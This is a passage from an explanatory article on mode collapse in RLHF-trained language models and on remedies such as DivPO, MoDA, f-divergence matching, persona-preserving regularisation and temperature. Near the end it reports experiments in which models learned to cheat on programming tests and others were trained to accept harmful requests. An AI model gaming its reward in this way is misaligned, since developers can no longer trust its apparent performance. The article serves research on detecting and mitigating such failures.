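In the lighthouse example, the habit raises the average reward by about 0.014 points, since 4.5% more answers earn an extra 0.32. Developers who monitored only the reward would see a tiny improvement. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem for mode collapse in general. The reward rises, the KL divergence settles and every answer gets a good rating, because each answer is rated on its own and the fault is visible only across many answers.

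Win rates don't measure diversity either. A judge sees one answer from each of two models and picks the better one, so a model can win while giving everyone the same answer, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that two fully trained models won more than 97% of story-writing comparisons with their base model, according to an automatic judge, while the average difference in meaning between their stories for the same prompt fell by 63%. In one of the two models, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who measured only vocabulary would have thought its stories had become more diverse.

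That study compared stories written for the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether stories for different prompts also converged. A win rate wouldn't show this either, because the judge never sees answers to different prompts together. A language model judge can better detect such convergence if it reads many answers at once and the developer asks it about variety. Some people who write prompts for a living already review many answers by hand. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026) had her husband and a graduate student run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find its rarer behaviours.

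### Remedies that change the reward

If the scorer favours weddings whatever the opening, the most direct remedy is to make relevance part of the score. This requires a scorer that can detect when a wedding doesn't fit the opening. Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, in which one answer responded to the prompt and the other to a related but different prompt. The best model scored the relevant answer higher in 92% of pairs. The worst did so in 47% and three others in 52% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer can't assume that a general reward model will penalise a change of subject.

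A separate relevance score requires extra computation and labels, and a model can also learn to exploit it during training. For example, a wedding that develops naturally out of a police story may be scored as relevant. The score addresses the problem of one topic taking over across prompts, but it doesn't stop a model from giving the same relevant answer every time. It would also hardly reduce mentions of goblins in otherwise relevant answers.

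A developer who knows which feature a reward model overrates may be able to edit the model without retraining it. The reward models that Liu and colleagues studied turn each answer into a long list of numbers h and calculate the score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. The team's method takes pairs in which the faulty answer scored higher than the good one and finds the directions in which their numbers differ. It then subtracts the part of w that lies along those directions. After this edit, the good answer scored higher 21.1 percentage points more often on the kinds of fault the team targeted.

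The edit takes little compute, but it affects other judgments. For example, one model's accuracy on hard mathematical comparisons fell from 36% to 29%. The edit did not target the off-topic pairs, and results on them ranged from 3 points worse to 18 points better. A developer could instead target the difference between matched wedding and rescue stories, although nobody is known to have tried this.

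#### Fresh labels on the trained model's outputs

Developers can pause training, ask people to compare the policy's new outputs, and refit the reward model before continuing. This gives labellers more chances to reject outputs that mention weddings where they don't belong.

If both continuations of Pearl's story end at a wedding, labellers can only choose the better wedding, and their choice gives the refitted reward model no information about whether the story should include one. At least some pairs should therefore contain one continuation that ends at a wedding and one that stays at the police station. The instructions should also include relevance as a criterion, because labellers who had to pick the happier text would still pick the wedding.

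Comparing answers one pair at a time would also leave a motif like the goblins in place. Rating batches of answers to different questions could address a motif that recurs across prompts, and rating batches of answers to the same prompt could address repetition among those answers. But a batch takes longer to read and still gives only one judgment, and the developer has to work out which answers caused a low rating. Labels also go out of date as the policy changes, so keeping them fresh is expensive.

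#### A separate model of each rater

The usual reward model combines everyone's judgments into one score. Suppose one rater in ten gives an answer 2 extra points for including a goblin, while the others don't care. A reward that averages their scores adds 0.2 points to any answer that includes one. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a goblin by e², or about 7.4, for all users.

A developer who records who gave each rating could train the reward model to predict each rater's score separately. The developer would then see which raters give extra points for goblins, and could leave those points out or have the model mention goblins only to users who share the taste. Sampling answers for different simulated raters might also restore some variety among answers to the same prompt, at least where the raters disagree.

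Training a separate model for each labeller requires enough judgments from each person, which is a serious problem when the dataset contains only a few thousand comparisons. It also wouldn't help if all the labellers shared the same bias. If all the labellers in a sentiment project had found weddings the happiest topic, every model would have favoured weddings too.

### Rewarding unusual answers

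Other methods keep the reward model but change how training uses it. The simplest is to strengthen the KL penalty. Dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, as described earlier, also counters repetition within a prompt.

Lanchantin and colleagues change which answers the policy learns from. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization or DivPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning stage. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO works as follows:

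1. The policy writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. With a margin of 30% and scores from 0 to 10, the groups are 7 and above and 3 and below.
3. The method picks the most unusual answer from the top group, y₊, and the most common one from the bottom group, y₋. It can measure unusualness by the policy's own probabilities, by word counts or by asking another language model.
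4. Training reduces the loss −ln σ(β ln[π(y₊|x)/ρ(y₊|x)] − β ln[π(y₋|x)/ρ(y₋|x)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the good answer y₊, relative to the reference model, more than that of the poor answer y₋. Training therefore makes good answers that the policy seldom writes more likely, and poor answers that it often writes less likely.

In one experiment, a Llama model invented a person's name, city of birth and occupation 10,000 times. Before training with DPO or DivPO, it produced the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and the share of distinct values, averaged over the three attributes, was 24%. That share fell to 9% after DPO and rose to 54% after DivPO, with both methods collecting new answers during training.

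The team also trained models to list five words for a story with a given title. With a margin of 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The paper's summary calls this an increase in "story diversity", but the effect on complete stories was smaller. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the paragraphs from DivPO's lists had about 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

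DivPO is designed to reduce repetition among answers to the same prompt, and its main drawback is that it requires sampling and scoring many answers (100 per prompt for the word lists). It could also reduce weddings in a police story if most answers contained one and a few high-scoring answers didn't, since those few would count as unusual. But if wedding endings scored far enough above the rest, no other ending would make the top-scoring group.

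DivPO might even worsen over-focus when a motif is rare. If one in a hundred answers to each prompt mentions a goblin, that answer is unusual for its prompt and could be chosen for that reason. Because DivPO compares only answers to the same prompt, this could happen on prompt after prompt, and training would then reinforce goblins across all of them.

#### A comparison from 2026

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares several such methods on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, including DARLING and the paper's own method, MoDA. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a variety score. MoDA gives the model a numbered role in its instructions ("You are role 1", and so on). The model answers each prompt in six roles, and an answer earns extra reward for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five if its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's answers.

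| Training method | Difference between answers to a prompt | Accuracy on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, with its own recipe | 0.185 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, with MoDA's training data | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

These figures are for models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. MoDA did best on both measures, but its developers ran the comparison, and its advantage varied. When asked to propose a future research paper, MoDA gave answers that were hardly more varied than the original model's (0.176 compared with 0.155) and scored slightly lower for quality. With reasoning switched on, MoDA greatly increased variety on a creative-writing test, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Training for variety without a quality threshold led to poor answers, and the team also had to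 penalise long answers and unexpected changes of language.

The comparison measures variety only among answers to the same prompt, which isn't enough to rule out a recurring motif. In one example from the paper, the original model was asked for a well-received book and named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). One example doesn't establish that a motif recurs across prompts, but the training reward wouldn't necessarily prevent it. If role 1 wrote about a wedding for every prompt and role 2 always wrote about a rescue, the answers to each prompt would still differ.

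### Matching a target distribution

An older line of work starts from the distribution of text that the developer wants and trains the policy to match it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the measure of mismatch matters. For the usual KL-penalised reward, the target is the best policy from the earlier formula, proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). RLHF minimises the KL divergence from the policy to this target. The paper also tries the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the total variation distance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

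All four measures are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, but a real policy usually doesn't, and the measures penalise different errors. As with the KL penalty, the direction used in RLHF mainly penalises the policy for writing text that is improbable under the target, while the opposite direction mainly penalises it for leaving out text that the target makes likely. At each step, training samples texts from the policy and compares their probabilities under the policy and the target. It then raises the probability of texts that the policy writes too rarely, by an amount that depends on the measure.

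One experiment used a sentiment reward similar to the one behind the wedding story. The reward was ln φ, where φ is the probability a classifier gave to a text being positive. With β set to 0.1, the target weighted each text by φ¹⁰. Unlike log odds, this reward can't rise above zero, so a text scored at 99.97% gets only about 10% more weight than one scored at 99%. Even so, RLHF's direction produced the most positive and least varied text. The opposite direction tended to preserve variety but align less well with the goal, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best balance. These differences persisted as the team increased the model from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

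Changing the measure can therefore reduce narrowing that comes from imperfect training, mainly within a prompt. It requires calculating probabilities under the target, and some measures make training noisier. Changing the measure also doesn't correct a bad target. If the scorer's bias and a small β produce a target in which 99.99% of stories are about weddings, a policy that matches it perfectly will write about weddings just as often.

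This approach also lets the developer specify how common a feature should be. The target is then proportional to ρ(y) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), where each φᵢ is a feature of a text and the weights λᵢ make the features appear at the chosen rates. Go and colleagues used it to aim for a set of biographies in which half had more female than male pronouns.

A developer could combine such a constraint with a reward to keep weddings at their original 0.1%. In the earlier example, where a wedding scores 4 points more than anything else, a weight of −8 would cancel its advantage at β = 0.5. This would address one topic or motif across prompts, but the developer has to know which one to limit, and a single overall rate could remove weddings from stories that call for them. Training may also miss the chosen rate. In another experiment, the team tried to make a model's text about Muslims as favourable as its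 text about Christians, but the score for text about Muslims rose from 68% of the Christian score to only 80% on average.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights. One term rewards unpredictable text, and the other penalizes text that is improbable under the reference model. With this method, called Soft Preference Learning, a developer can encourage variety without also tying the policy more closely to the reference model. The paper reports more varied answers, but this too is a remedy for repetition among answers to the same prompt. It also adds another setting to tune, and the reward for unpredictable text doesn't distinguish a new topic from new wording.

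### Keeping a habit in its own context

None of these methods specifically stops a habit from spreading out of the context in which the reward applied. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments on goblins under different system prompts appear above, propose persona-preserving regularisation for this purpose. During training under one system prompt, the method also runs the model without that prompt and penalises it for answering differently from its original version. If f₀ is the original model, f the model in training and s₀ the default context with no added system prompt, the loss for supervised training is

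ordinary loss + average over requests x of KL(f₀(·|s₀,x), f(·|s₀,x)).

The model can then change its behaviour under the training prompt, but has to stay close to its old behaviour in the default context. The team expected this to protect other contexts too, because those contexts share the default persona.

In models trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the training prompt, the rate rose slightly, to 61.0% for Qwen and 64.0% for Llama. The method therefore limits the habit's spread to other prompts but doesn't remove it under the training prompt. At OpenAI, it might have reduced goblin mentions for users of other personalities while users of the Nerdy personality continued to see them.

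The method's strongest result comes from reinforcement learning, but it concerns cheating rather than topics. In the programming experiment described earlier, the method's penalty cut the cheating rate from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also eliminated cheating, but it held back useful learning. Accuracy under that prompt rose from 38.0% to only 40.7%, compared with 44.2% for the new method and 45.4% with no penalty.

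Here the cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the goblins had remained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the trick, so the reward had little cheating to reinforce. In the goblin experiment, the model didn't have to discover the word because every training example contained it.

It is uncertain how well this would work for a rare motif that a reward reinforces. The team used a weight of 0.05 in reinforcement learning. At that weight, the penalty for goblins rising from 0.1% to 1% of answers, as in the earlier example, would be only about 0.0007 points, so a small advantage in reward could outweigh it. The method also needs extra computation for the default context, and it needs a clean original model. If goblins have already entered the general training data, the penalty would help preserve them. The penalty would not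 have helped with the weddings, because there was no separate context to protect.

### Changing the output after training

The simplest remedy is to sample more randomly by raising the temperature. Janus tried this on text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and the reply about bugs went from nearly unchanged at a temperature of 1.4 to nonsense at 1.9. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An invented example shows why no setting in between would have worked well. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share almost all of the remaining 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001%. At a temperature of 1.6, the first token would still have a probability of about 85%, but the nonsensical tokens would now share about 4%, enough to produce one every 27 tokens or so if every position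 were like this.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60.2% | 16.0% | 23.8% |

At a temperature of 1.4, the model still nearly always picks the most probable token, and after a small departure the text can return to its attractor. At 1.9, the model is more likely to pick a nonsensical token than a sensible alternative because there are so many nonsensical ones. The chance of writing 20 tokens without any nonsensical ones is about 0.4%. Janus also considered removing the most probable tokens, but sometimes these are the only correct ones, as in the second half of a word.

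Lanchantin and colleagues likewise found that changing the temperature didn't solve the repetition in the people their models invented, because quality fell sharply. Temperature is easy to change and can help with mild repetition within a prompt. But it acts on one token at a time and doesn't remove a preference for a topic, so a model that favors weddings can still write about them, just with more surprising adjectives.

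*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores selected layers of a model to their weights from before instruction tuning and reward training, without retraining. It chooses the layers using a simple task where variety and quality are both easy to measure. The paper reports substantial gains in variety while quality stayed high. A developer has to search for the right layers, and restoring them may erase other things the model learned. The method is meant to reduce repetition within a prompt, and its effect on a recurring topic is unknown. The habit of mentioning goblins might be a good test, since Zhao and colleagues found that it depended most on the middle layers of the small models they examined.

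An instruction such as the line OpenAI added to Codex is even quicker to apply. It makes the forbidden words less likely while it is in the prompt, but doesn't change the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues showed the limits of such instructions with a different behaviour. They trained a model to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. An explicit instruction to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none.

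An instruction not to mention goblins can reduce their spread into other contexts, but only in conversations that include it and only as far as the model follows it. It adds a few tokens to each conversation and may stop the model from mentioning goblins when the user wants them. To remove the preference itself, developers have to correct the reward, filter the training data as OpenAI did, and retrain the model.
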